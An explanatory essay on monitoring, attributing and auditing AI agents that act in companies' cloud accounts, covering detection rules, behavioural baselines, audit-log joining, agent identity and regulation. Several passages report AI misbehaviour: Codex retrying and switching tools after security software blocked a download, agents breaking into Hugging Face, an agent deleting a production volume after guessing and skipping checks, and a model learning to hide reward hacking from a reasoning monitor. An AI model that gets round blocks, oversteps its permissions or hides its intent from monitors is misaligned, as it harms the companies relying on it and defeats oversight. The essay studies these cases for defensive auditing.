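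Microsoft's *Insider risk management for agents* (2026), a roadmap entry for a product in development, compares agents to human insiders who process data at machine speed. The comparison is fair on access, because an agent has real permissions inside the company, but the assumptions behind the four methods apply less well to agents.

### Two operators behind one name

Once a developer's agent starts using the developer's personal account, that account no longer identifies a single operator. On AWS, context keys or a separate role for the agent can distinguish some of the agent's requests from the developer's.

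Location checks can also raise false alarms. Microsoft flags "atypical travel", meaning two sign-ins from places far apart. If a developer works in Manchester and her agent signs in on her behalf from a data centre in Virginia, the sign-ins may look as if someone has stolen her password. But a recording of her screen may miss the agent if it works in the background.

Some alerts use the type of credential to separate people from automation. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Agent Created by IAM User or Root* is a ready-made alert for CloudTrail that does this. Bedrock is AWS's service for running AI models, and customers can use it to create agents that call outside programs. Elastic wants to catch an intruder who creates such an agent to keep a foothold in the account. The alert fires when a `CreateAgent` request succeeds and the log entry meets this condition:

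```
aws.cloudtrail.user_identity.type: ("IAMUser" or "Root")
```

An IAM user is an identity with its own long-lived password or keys, and root is the account owner. Elastic treats both as human credentials. It excludes assumed-role sessions because pipelines legitimately use them to create agents, in ways that vary too much between customers for one rule to suit everyone.

But Elastic acknowledges that engineers who use their company's single sign-on also work under assumed roles, so the exclusion removes many people along with the automation. The alert can't fire when a pipeline creates an agent, when an engineer creates one through single sign-on, or when a coding agent creates one using the pipeline's or the engineer's role. However, a coding agent with an IAM user's keys would count as human. Elastic advises customers to deploy production agents through roles. In a company that always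 does so, the alert would hardly ever fire, so a lack of alerts would mean very little.

Excluding assumed roles from the alert is defensible for a rule that has to work for every customer, but a single company knows its own roles and can narrow the exclusion. Elastic recommends restricting the permission to create agents to specific deployment roles. A company with a list of those roles could alert on every assumed role not on the list. This would still miss an agent that works inside a deployment role and creates another agent nobody asked for. To catch that, the team would have to check that each new agent matches an approved change.

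### Speed, retries and parallel work

Agents also set off alerts that security teams wrote to detect intruders. *When AI agents look like attackers*, by the security company Sophos, examined a week of alerts from Windows machines in June 2026 (covered in The Hacker News, 2026). Among the alerts that blocked something an agent had started, 56.2 percent concerned access to stored credentials and 28.8 percent concerned running programs, measured by the number of machines affected. These are shares of the alerts, so they don't show how often an agent's session triggers one. In one case, an agent decrypted browser credentials to automate a browser session, which Sophos considers almost certainly harmless.

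Codex tried to download Python from its official website, but Sophos's software blocked the command. Codex tried a variation one second later, tried several more about ten minutes after that, and then switched to a different download tool, which the software also blocked. Sophos notes that changing tools after a failure once distinguished a live attacker from a simple script, but that harmless agents now do it routinely.

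If a team exempts everything a known agent starts, it will also miss harmful commands. Elastic says such alerts are hard to investigate because the parent program is a trusted coding agent, while the programs running under it resemble an attack. Sophos would adjust some rules for known agents but keep others, because reading stored passwords is risky whoever does it. That seems better than exempting everything, and it fits the case for basing alerts on a command's effect.

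Recorded sessions are harder to review when an agent does the work, because it works so fast. A reviewer can watch an engineer's two-hour session at double speed, but an agent may run dozens of commands in a minute, in several sessions at once. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company used an AI model to rebuild the timeline from more than 17,000 logged actions, according to Netwrix's *System logs* (2026). A reviewer might also question an engineer about work at three in the morning, but that is normal for an agent on a schedule.

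### A baseline for deletions

Suppose a person at a company deletes an average of 2 cloud resources an hour, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and an agent deletes an average of 30, with a standard deviation of 10. The company raises an alert when an hourly count is more than three standard deviations above the average. The threshold is 2 + 3 × 1.5 = 6.5 deletions an hour for the person and 30 + 3 × 10 = 60 for the agent.

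| Activity in one hour | Against the person's baseline | Against the agent's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes 40 temporary resources | (40 − 2) / 1.5 = 25.3, alert | (40 − 30) / 10 = 1.0, no alert |
| The agent deletes one production volume | (1 − 2) / 1.5 = −0.7, no alert | (1 − 30) / 10 = −2.9, no alert |

Giving the agent its own baseline removes the false alarm but doesn't help detect the deletion of the production volume. If the rule also flagged unusually quiet hours, the lone deletion would come close to triggering it, but only because the agent had done so little else. If the agent had deleted the volume along with its usual 30 resources, the count would have been 31, too close to normal to be flagged.

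Detecting unusual activity is even harder when the person and the agent share a role, because the agent's normal work can hide a very unusual hour for the person. If their hourly deletion counts vary independently, the combined average is 32 and the standard deviation is √(1.5² + 10²), or about 10.1, so the threshold rises to about 62. If the person deletes 20 resources in an hour, which is 12 standard deviations above her own average, and the agent deletes its usual 30, the total is 50 and no alert fires.

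Running agents in parallel has the opposite effect. Four copies of the agent would average 120 deletions an hour, twice the threshold set for one copy, so the alert would fire almost every hour until somebody changed it to count each session separately.

A more useful baseline would record what kinds of resources a role deletes and where. If the agent's role has never deleted a production volume, the first such deletion is unusual even if it occurs among many other deletions. Microsoft does something similar for agents with their own Entra identity. Its system learns each agent's normal activity and flags access to an unfamiliar resource, a spike in sign-ins, or a failed attempt to reach something the agent isn't authorised to use. None of these detections works in real time. Microsoft describes all three as possible signs of an attacker, but an agent that guessed wrong could just as easily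 access an unfamiliar resource or try to reach one it isn't authorised to use.

Unfamiliar activity is also common, so alerts about it can overwhelm a team. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested several detection methods on a simulated company with 200 employees and 23 services. Baselines for each person, device, service and job found 56 percent of the attacks but raised 317 false alarms a day. When limited to ten false alarms a day, they found 7 percent. A method that combined weak signals about connected people, devices and services found 71 percent within the same limit. The simulated logs were complete, which real logs rarely are, and the test covered attacks, not agents' mistakes. Still, it suggests that a departure from baseline works better as one signal among several than as an alert by itself.

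Anomaly detection has long been difficult when monitoring people. In discussing insider threats, *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) notes that each user's habits shift, that analysts have to keep adjusting the models of normal behavior, and that the models produce more false alarms than analysts can review. Experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) considered anomaly detection the best available way to catch an AI threat that nobody has seen before, but the study also found that hand-written signatures of known threats had historically worked better in security. The deletion of a production volume is a known threat, so a company can write a rule for it.

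### Identifying an agent by its behaviour

Vendors publish lists of behaviour that supposedly reveals an agent. Netwrix lists speed, near-instant retries with corrected commands, little wasted effort and a large volume of log entries, but concedes that a well-written script can show all of them. Netwrix has a reason to play down the question of who was acting, because it sells a product that tracks file changes whoever makes them, but measured evidence supports its concession.

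Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, built 12 artificial agents on a Windows machine and compared them with nine harmless workloads. Three of the workloads were "behavioural twins", which ran the same program as an agent but connected it to an ordinary service, such as an index of Python packages. The researchers tried two rules for detecting a program with an open web connection and a shell running underneath it. One rule covered only common script-running programs, and the other covered all programs.

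| Detector | Agents detected, of 12 | Twins wrongly flagged, of 3 | Other harmless workloads flagged, of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection and shell, script-running programs only | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Connection and shell, any program | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| The researchers' detector | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The other false alarm was an ordinary software package installation. Canale and Soulis's own detector did better because it also checked whether the program was connected to a known AI service. Its perfect score calls for some caution because they changed two of its rules after seeing results on the same test, and it detected two of the agents in only three of five runs. Detection also depends on timing. Scans at random moments found an intermittently active agent 15 times out of 40.

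Checking for a connection to an AI service requires a sensor on the developer's laptop, because the cloud provider's audit log doesn't record that connection.

Finer details of behaviour might still distinguish agents. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) tries to identify the model and harness behind an attack from the traces left on the target, assuming that different agents act differently on the same system. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) compares web agents with people and traditional web crawlers. Neither paper studies cloud administration, where a developer and her agent may send exactly the same request.

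### Commands chosen at run time

A deployment script is much easier to monitor than a person or an agent, because an auditor can compare the commands that ran with those in the file. An agent chooses its commands as it goes, so two runs of the same task can differ. Across 8,000 runs, *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found an average of 2.3 to 4.2 distinct sequences of actions for the same input, depending on the model.

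*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how similar an agent's tool order and arguments are when it repeats a task. Six models each ran 19 simulated office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting, ten times. Tool order was scored by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's list of tools into another's, dividing by the length of the longer list, and subtracting the result from 1. The score for arguments was the number of settings two calls shared, divided by the number that appeared in either. The averages were 0.87 for tool order and 0.69 for arguments, where 1 means identical.

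For cloud deletions, the lower score matters more. Suppose an agent lists the databases and then deletes `orders-test` in one run and `orders` in another, both in the same region. The tool order is identical, so it scores 1. The deletion calls have the same region but different names, so their arguments score 1/3. A monitor that compared only tool order would treat the runs as the same.

In Yagubyan's tests, differences in arguments had no significant relation to whether the task succeeded, and he calls them benign. That is plausible for the wording of an email search but clearly not for the name of a database. He also suggests checking only the first two tool calls, since 60 percent of first divergences occurred there. This would work poorly for deletions, because an agent that inspects resources before deleting anything makes its most dangerous call late. His result on vague requests is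 more useful here. Vague requests lowered the argument score to 0.52, compared with 0.72 for clearly specified tasks, which fits the finding of Ji and colleagues that agents often guess at a target the user hasn't named.

### Model updates

An agent needs a new baseline of normal behavior when its model changes, as a person does after changing jobs. The security team can learn of a job change from the personnel department, but a model's developer can change the model without the customer doing anything. If fifty agents use that model, all of them may change on the same day, and comparing them with one another won't reveal it.

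Some evidence suggests that a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same, though some of that evidence is weak. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an effect that appeared in a date-stamped version of GPT-4o in May 2026 and was completely absent from all eight repeat runs in June. The researchers infer a silent update, but they had only one such case.

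*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function that passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspect a change in the provider's infrastructure, but a model's output varies from run to run even without such a change. In older tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the review reports, the same version gave inconsistent results in 2.8 and 7.0 percent of cases, respectively. A company therefore has to measure this ordinary variation before it can tell that a model has changed.

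*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes that whenever an agent gets a new model version, it should be suspended, its baseline discarded, and the agent tested again before it returns to work, with no exceptions for the two most closely controlled groups of agents. This strict procedure is reasonable for an agent that can delete production data, but it can't help with an update that nobody announces. To catch such updates, a company could also give its agents the same small set of practice tasks every night in a test account and look for a change larger than the usual variation.

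### Motive and deterrence

Insider-threat programmes look for reasons someone might do harm. Microsoft offers a template for detecting data theft by departing users, and CTHFM's *Insider Risk Management Templates*, a guide for security analysts, describes another that is triggered by poor performance reviews, demotions or threatening messages. An agent can't leave a job or resent a demotion, but the person instructing it can, so these signals still matter when monitoring an agent that works on someone's behalf.

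Signals based on actions carry over more easily from human operators to agents. Microsoft's *Configure agent-specific risk detection controls* advises customers to add agents to their insider-risk policies in the same way as users, and warns that an agent not covered by those policies generates no risk signal even if it sends data out of the company. This is sound advice for data theft, but it does little to address the more common problem of an agent that deletes the wrong thing while trying to help.

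Monitoring also deters people, who know that they could lose their jobs. It is less clear whether it deters an agent, because a statement about monitoring is also text that can affect a model's output. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which some agents were told that a human auditor was reviewing their chat. Those agents posted about their own tasks twice as often, mostly to point out a contradictory test. They also cheated slightly less, though the researchers treat that comparison as exploratory. The agents may have treated the auditor as someone to report problems to.

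Other results also offer little support for deterrence. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) found that a threat of shutdown had no effect. A separate cue influenced some models but not DeepSeek or Qwen, although those two had most often cited deterrence when refusing to take shortcuts. In tests of agents making market decisions, *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) found that telling agents they were monitored generally reduced collusion only marginally and, in one condition, increased it significantly. None of these experiments concerned cloud deletions. A company can easily add a warning to an agent's instructions, but it shouldn't count the warning as a safeguard, partly because an agent that has mistaken one database for another has no reason to be deterred.

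### The agent's account of itself

After an accident, an investigator would normally ask the operator what happened, and people ask agents too. Darren Guccione, the co-founder of Keeper Security, told ITPro that the PocketOS agent's explanation was "revealing" because the agent wrote that it had guessed and skipped checks.

An agent generates its explanation in the same way as its other output. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a language model has no access to the internal process behind its earlier answer, so it can't report on that process as a witness would. A different model, given the PocketOS session record and asked for a first-person confession, would probably write a similar one even though it had deleted nothing.

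Some of the confession is still useful because an investigator can check it. The agent said it hadn't read Railway's documentation or checked whether the volume was shared between environments, and a complete session record would show whether it had done either. The agent also said it "guessed", which no command in the record can confirm. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) similarly argues that a plausible rationale may suggest a hypothesis but doesn't establish what caused the decision.

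Reasoning written before the action can also mislead. In one test, *Project Ariadne* (2026) forced an agent to accept a premise denying that people cause climate change. The agent's final answer barely changed, so the altered reasoning evidently hadn't determined it.

People can't reliably explain their own decisions either. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites 1977 experiments by Nisbett and Wilson in which healthy people gave plausible but false reasons for preferring one item to another. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* found that models justified shortcuts with the same techniques that criminologists had described in human offenders.

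The difference between questioning an engineer and questioning an agent is smaller than it may seem, but it matters in an investigation. An engineer may remember a phone call or a colleague's remark that no log contains, and investigators can later hold her to what she said. An agent that starts a new session usually has only the record it is given, which investigators can read directly.

### The case that agents are easier to watch

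Some developers of monitoring tools are more optimistic. A harness can save all the text that enters or leaves a model, whereas an employer can't record an engineer's thoughts or every document she glances at. *BekchiAI* (2026) describes a platform that logs every model call, tool call and web address, compares the tools an agent planned to use with those it used, and lets an operator stop the agent remotely.

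There is evidence that reading an agent's reasoning helps a monitor. *Truthgate* (2026) cites a study of reward hacking, where a model passes a task's tests without properly doing the task. Monitors that read the model's reasoning caught two such hacks 95 percent of the time, while monitors limited to actions and outputs caught them 60 percent of the time. The study also found that a model trained too heavily against a monitor that reads its reasoning learned to hide its intent and continued hacking.

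The optimistic view holds best for agents that a company runs in its own harness. The BekchiAI platform receives data only from agents that include its software, which regularly checks for an instruction to stop. The instruction therefore takes effect at the next check, which may be too late to prevent a deletion that needs only one request. If a developer installed an agent privately, the company may have only the developer's name in the audit log, and may know less about what happened than if she had typed the commands herself.

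The strongest advantage of monitoring an agent is that an investigator can replay its decisions. She can restore the agent's context from the session record and run the next step a hundred times with the real cloud account disconnected, whereas she can't return an engineer to the same situation with the same knowledge. If the agent chooses the wrong database in 40 of those runs, the mistake wasn't a rare event. If giving the database's full name in the instruction reduces that number to 2, the vague instruction accounts for most of the risk. The test works only with the same version of the model, so the company should save the version's name with the session record and run the test before the provider retires that version.

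## Reconstructing who is responsible for a command

When an agent deletes something that people needed, an auditor has to find out who or what started the run, which agent and model version acted, whose permissions it used, who approved the work, and what the command did. Usually no single system records all five. Two industry coalitions told the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that companies must be able to reconstruct events and assign responsibility when agents fail. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that they want durable logs, clear attribution of actions, and a way to distinguish what a person intended from what the agent executed.

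### One deletion in four records

Suppose an online shop runs its pipeline on GitHub and its systems on AWS. At 16:02, Priya merges a change to the shop's code, which starts pipeline run 90210. The run ends with a cleanup job, in which an agent deletes unused databases, following instructions that Elena wrote in May. Tomas approves the job at 16:10. At 16:14, the agent deletes `reports-eu`, a database that the finance team opens once a quarter.

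The job has no stored AWS password. It uses OpenID Connect, a standard that lets one service vouch for an identity to another. GitHub gives the job a signed token made up of claims, which are statements about the run:

```
{
  "sub": "repo:shop/infra:environment:production",
  "sha": "4f1c9e...",
  "event_name": "push",
  "actor": "priya",
  "run_id": "90210",
  "run_attempt": "1"
}
```

The job sends this token to AWS, which checks GitHub's signature on it and compares its claims with the conditions on the role. If they match, AWS issues temporary credentials. AWS logs that step like any other API call, with the time, the requester and the address. The deletion therefore leaves four records.

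| Record | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Pipeline run | Priya's merge of commit `4f1c9e` started run 90210, and Tomas approved the cleanup job |
| Credential | At 16:11 AWS issued credentials for the role `cleanup-agent`, with the session name `run-90210-1` |
| Session record | The model's name, Elena's instructions, and the command the agent ran at 16:14:09 |
| Audit event | `DeleteDBInstance` on `reports-eu` at 16:14:10, with no final snapshot |

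To join them, the auditor needs a field that appears in both records of a pair.

| Records | Joining field | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline run and credential | The `sub` claim | GitHub signs it |
| Pipeline run and session record | `run_id` and `run_attempt` | GitHub sets them, and a hook copies them |
| Pipeline run and audit event | Role session name | The job's settings |
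| Credential and session record | Role session name | The harness asks AWS for it when the run starts |
| Credential and audit event | Access key ID | AWS generates it |
| Session record and audit event | Request ID | AWS generates it, and the harness has to save it |

The first of these joins doesn't identify a single run by default, because AWS copies the `sub` claim into its log but not the run number, and `sub` is the same for every production job in the repository. To identify the run, the team has to put the run number into the role session name. Otherwise, GitHub's standard step for signing in to AWS uses the name `GitHubActions` for every run.

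A session name is also only a label that the requester chooses. In AWS's guide to CloudTrail investigations, the suspicious session is named `dev-migration-script` in the text but `threat-actor-session` in the CloudTrail sample. An auditor who searched for one name would miss entries under the other. The access key ID is safer to search for, because AWS generates a new one each time it issues temporary credentials.

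The auditor can answer all five questions by joining the four records, but the answers don't settle who is to blame. Priya started the run, though her change had nothing to do with databases. Tomas approved the job before the agent had picked anything to delete, so nobody approved the deletion. The commit hash identifies the exact text of Elena's instructions, which told the agent to remove databases without a connection in the past 30 days. That rule works for most databases, but not for one that people open quarterly.

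Somebody also gave the role permission to delete databases. To identify that person, the auditor needs a fifth record, the log entry for that permission change, which may be a year old. Amazon attributed the Kiro outage to a misconfigured role, and an auditor could check that explanation only with such an entry.

The `actor` claim also may not identify the person responsible. If a schedule had started the run, the claim would normally name the last person to edit the schedule, who may never have looked at the cleanup job.

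### When a link is missing

Without the session record, the auditor can prove that run 90210 deleted the database but not that a model chose to delete it, because an ordinary script in the same job would use the same role and session name. The auditor also can't identify the model's version, which neither GitHub nor AWS records, or replay the decision.

If the pipeline record is gone, the credential entry still shows that GitHub identified the job as a production job in the shop's repository, but not who merged the change or whether anyone approved the job. If the credential entry is missing instead, the audit event still contains `run-90210-1`, but the auditor can't confirm that the name belonged to that run.

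Without the audit event, the command, its printed reply and the missing database are still good evidence that the command deleted the database, but another request may have deleted it first.

All four records can also exist with no field in common. The auditor then has to match them by resource and time, which works for a single deletion when little else is happening but fails when three cleanup runs overlap. Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI*, notes that security teams can tell what an agent is allowed to do and asks whether they can prove what it did. Most companies probably have the records for such a proof but lack the shared fields to link them.

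### Sign-ins from a laptop

When an agent runs on a developer's laptop, there is no pipeline run to trace, so the trail has to begin with the developer's sign-in. Classmethod's *Trying Out the New "OAuth Authentication" Feature of the AWS MCP Server* (2026) reports that the server has supported OAuth, a standard for giving a program limited access without a password, since 9 July 2026. When the agent first calls the server, a browser opens, and the developer signs in to AWS and approves the program requesting access. AWS then gives the program a token that lasts an hour and can be renewed for up to 12 hours.

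CloudTrail logs the user's consent as `AuthorizeOAuth2Access` and each new token as `CreateOAuth2Token`. AWS says both entries include the sign-in session's identifier, but in its samples only the token entry does, in the `signInSessionArn` field. An auditor may therefore have to match the consent to the token by the program's client ID, the user and the time.

API calls made with the token carry the same identifier in the context key `aws:SignInSessionArn`. AWS recommends using it to trace a call back to the sign-in. But its samples don't include an entry for such a call, so a company should make a test call and find the field before relying on it.

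A developer can give her agent five jobs in a morning under one sign-in, and the calls from all five will have the same identifier. The auditor still needs the session record to tell which calls belong to which job.

Automated agents can get a token without a browser by presenting AWS credentials they already have. Nobody signs in or consents, so the token is traced back to a role. A company can block this method with the condition `signin:OAuthGrantType`. Blocking it makes sense for roles that only people at laptops should use, because a person must then consent to every token.

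### After the protocol dropped its sessions

Until July 2026, an MCP server could group an agent's calls by a session identifier that the client repeated in the `Mcp-Session-Id` header. The protocol then removed both the header and sessions (Model Context Protocol, 2026), because a session tied a client to one copy of a server, which made it awkward to run several copies. Auditors therefore lost the simplest way to collect everything an agent did through one connection.

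AWS's *MCP went stateless* describes two replacements. One is trace context, an existing web standard for following a request through several systems. Its main field, `traceparent`, contains a 32-character identifier for the whole trace and a 16-character identifier for the step. OpenTelemetry uses the same identifiers, so a company that records its agents' sessions with OpenTelemetry can match a tool call to the exact step in the session. This is more precise than the old header, which identified only the connection.

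The trace identifier should also appear in CloudTrail, because the protocol places it among a request's parameters and AWS's log entry for a tool call copies those exactly. But AWS's sample entry dates from the old protocol, so this is unconfirmed. The client sets the identifier itself, so it helps link records but doesn't prove where a request came from.

The other replacement is an identifier that the server creates when it needs to keep state between calls. The model passes it back as an ordinary argument. Calls that don't need saved state, such as a single deletion, may not have one. AWS warns that a server must check on every call that the caller owns the identifier, so two entries with the same identifier may come from different agents.

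Clients are supposed to identify themselves on each request, but the specification makes this a recommendation ("SHOULD").

The revision also changes how many requests one decision can produce. If the server's reply gets lost, the client must resend the call. If the server wants a confirmation, it returns a result marked `input_required`, and the client repeats the original call with the user's answer. Two requests to delete `reports-eu` may reflect one decision, so an auditor who counts requests would overstate what the agent tried to do.

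Older clients can keep using sessions, and many companies will have both kinds of traffic for a while. AWS advises logging the protocol version of every request so that a team knows when the old traffic has stopped. An auditor also needs the version to know which grouping method applies to each request.

### Keeping the records intact

An agent can often write to the machine it runs on, which may include the file that holds its own session record. The harness should therefore send each entry to storage in a separate account as soon as it is recorded, using a role that can add entries but can't change or delete them. If the harness sends the record only when the run ends, a run that crashes leaves no record in that account.

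CloudTrail log files can be checked for changes and deletions. AWS calculates a hash of each log file it delivers. Every hour it lists the new hashes in a digest file, adds the hash of the previous digest, and signs the result. The command `aws cloudtrail validate-logs` checks the hashes and signatures and reports any file that someone has changed or removed. It can't restore a file or show whether the trail was logging the right events.

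A company can protect session records in the same way by chaining the entries. If *r*ₙ is entry number *n* and H is the hash function, then

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁ + *r*ₙ)

where + means joining the two pieces of text. If somebody edits entry 40 of a 200-entry session, every hash from the 40th onwards stops matching. Anyone who can rewrite the whole file can also recalculate the hashes, so the company should copy the latest hash to a separate account every few minutes. The chain protects an entry only from the moment the harness writes it. A false statement by the model stays false, with a valid hash.

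How long to keep the records depends on how long a loss can go unnoticed. The finance team in the example might not open `reports-eu` again for a full quarter, which can last 92 days. AWS's free event history covers 90 days, and GitHub deletes job logs after 90 days by default. With these settings, most of the records could disappear two days before anyone asked about the database.

### Full records and privacy

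Keeping session records for a long time conflicts with privacy, because they can contain customer data that the agent printed and they document how a named employee works. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows organizations to hold only the personal data they need for a purpose, and only for as long as they need it. It also often gives people a right to have their data erased. A company that stores complete session records for seven years in a form that nobody can delete may be unable to comply.

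The company can ease the conflict by splitting the record. It can keep the run number, session name, model version, command, request ID and a hash of the full text for a long time. It stores the text itself separately for a shorter period, perhaps six months, which it extends if it opens an investigation. Deleting the text doesn't break the chain, because the chain was built on the hash.

The hash should cover a random value as well as the text, and the company should delete the random value when it deletes the text. Otherwise, somebody could guess a short text, such as a customer's name, and test the guess against the hash. The skeleton may still contain personal data, since it can identify the developer, so the company should limit access to it too.

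An auditor who arrives after the text is gone can prove which command ran but not what the agent had been told. This limitation is probably acceptable for most deletions, because somebody usually notices them within six months.

### Acting as the user or under a separate identity

Some companies let an agent act as its user, using her sign-in and permissions. The advantages are that the agent can't do anything she couldn't do herself, nobody has to maintain hundreds of extra identities, and every request is tied to a known person. AWS's OAuth sign-in works this way and gives the program no permissions beyond the user's. There is also established law on delegation, although Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* notes that it was written for human representatives such as estate agents.

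NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, rejects this arrangement. An agent that runs commands under a local user's account can impersonate her, which undermines non-repudiation, meaning proof strong enough that a person can't credibly deny an action. A developer could blame her agent for a database she deleted, or be unable to clear herself if the agent deleted it. NIST wants agents to have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them. A company could then shut off the agent without locking out the developer.

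If an agent has its own identity but many people share it, the log doesn't show which of them asked for a command. The agent may also have permissions that the person who asked lacks. A commentator quoted by Enterprise Security Tech wants every agent to have a human owner who signs off on what it can do. That helps establish who granted the permissions, but the owner isn't necessarily the person who asked for the command.

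The two positions are closer than they sound, because a token can carry both names. OAuth's token exchange standard has a claim for this, called `act`:

```
{ "sub": "priya", "act": { "sub": "cleanup-agent" } }
```

Here the agent acts for Priya under its own name. The standard calls this delegation, as distinct from impersonation, in which the agent appears as Priya. NIST's binding of an agent to a user is much the same as delegation.

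The remaining difficulty is that every system that handles the command has to pass on both names and log them. An AWS log entry has one main identity, so the second name has to go into the session name, a tag or the `sourceIdentity` field, which AWS preserves when one role assumes another.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes giving each agent a short-lived identity. The identity would be tied to a signature of the agent's current code and model, and checked at every critical operation. This would show which model acted, information that today depends on the harness. It is hard to see how this would work for a model that the customer reaches over the internet, because the customer can't inspect the model and has to accept the name the developer reports.

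There is a strong case for giving an agent in an unattended pipeline its own identity, since no user is present whose identity it could use. On a laptop, the agent can use the developer's identity as long as something else, such as AWS's context keys, marks its requests. A separate role is still better for an agent that uses a shell.

### NIST's project

NIST has worked on this question since February 2026, when *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked for comments on a possible project. The draft is mostly questions, including how to keep tamper-proof logs of an agent's actions and intent and how to link those actions to a person's authorisation. Deployment pipelines that use agents are one of its three suggested use cases. Ryan Galluzzo of NIST later reported that there were around 650 responses and that more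 respondents wanted to adapt existing standards than to replace them.

NIST (2026) finalised its guidance on protecting access tokens in September. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, these include an identity for each agent that is traceable to whoever launched it, and a tamper-evident trail that the agent can't alter. NIST concedes that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten.

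The work isn't finished. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's page at NIST's cybersecurity centre, still invites comments, and a practice guide is to follow. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that federal agencies now have to use for AI.)

### Which rules require these records

The EU's AI Act requires logging only for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require their providers and the organisations using them to keep the logs they control for at least six months. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties. For listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, the start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

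An agent that deletes unused databases for a shop wouldn't normally be high-risk under the EU AI Act, but one that served as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure could be. A bank's model for deciding on loans is high-risk, but Article 12 is mainly about logging how the model operates and doesn't require a record of who ran the command that deployed it. The Digital Operational Resilience Act is more relevant for European financial firms. Since January 2025, its technical rules have required them to log access, changes and IT operations, whether or not AI is involved.

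The closest US federal document is a voluntary set of ten practices for handling incidents with AI agents, which NIST and two security agencies published on 16 October 2026. The practices are aimed mainly at organisations that train or evaluate agents. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that this leaves the victims dangerously exposed.

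Even so, the document shows why an auditor needs to know where an instruction came from. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that break its operator's limits. An action caused by prompt injection counts as instructed, so two identical deletions could belong in different categories, and only the session record would show which one was instructed.

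Ordinary security audits affect far more companies. A SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines a company's controls, covers whether the company authorises, tests and approves changes to its systems. ISO 27001, an international security standard, includes controls for logging, managing identities and synchronising clocks. Synchronised clocks help auditors match records by time. PCI DSS, the payment card industry's standard, requires companies to keep twelve months of logs, with the latest three months available immediately. Each entry must identify the user, event, time and affected resource.

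None of these standards requires a record of the model's version or the agent's instructions. An auditor who sampled the deletion of `reports-eu` would ask for evidence of approval, and the shop would produce the record of Tomas's click at 16:10. Whether that counts as approval depends on whether the auditor asks what Tomas could see when he approved the job.
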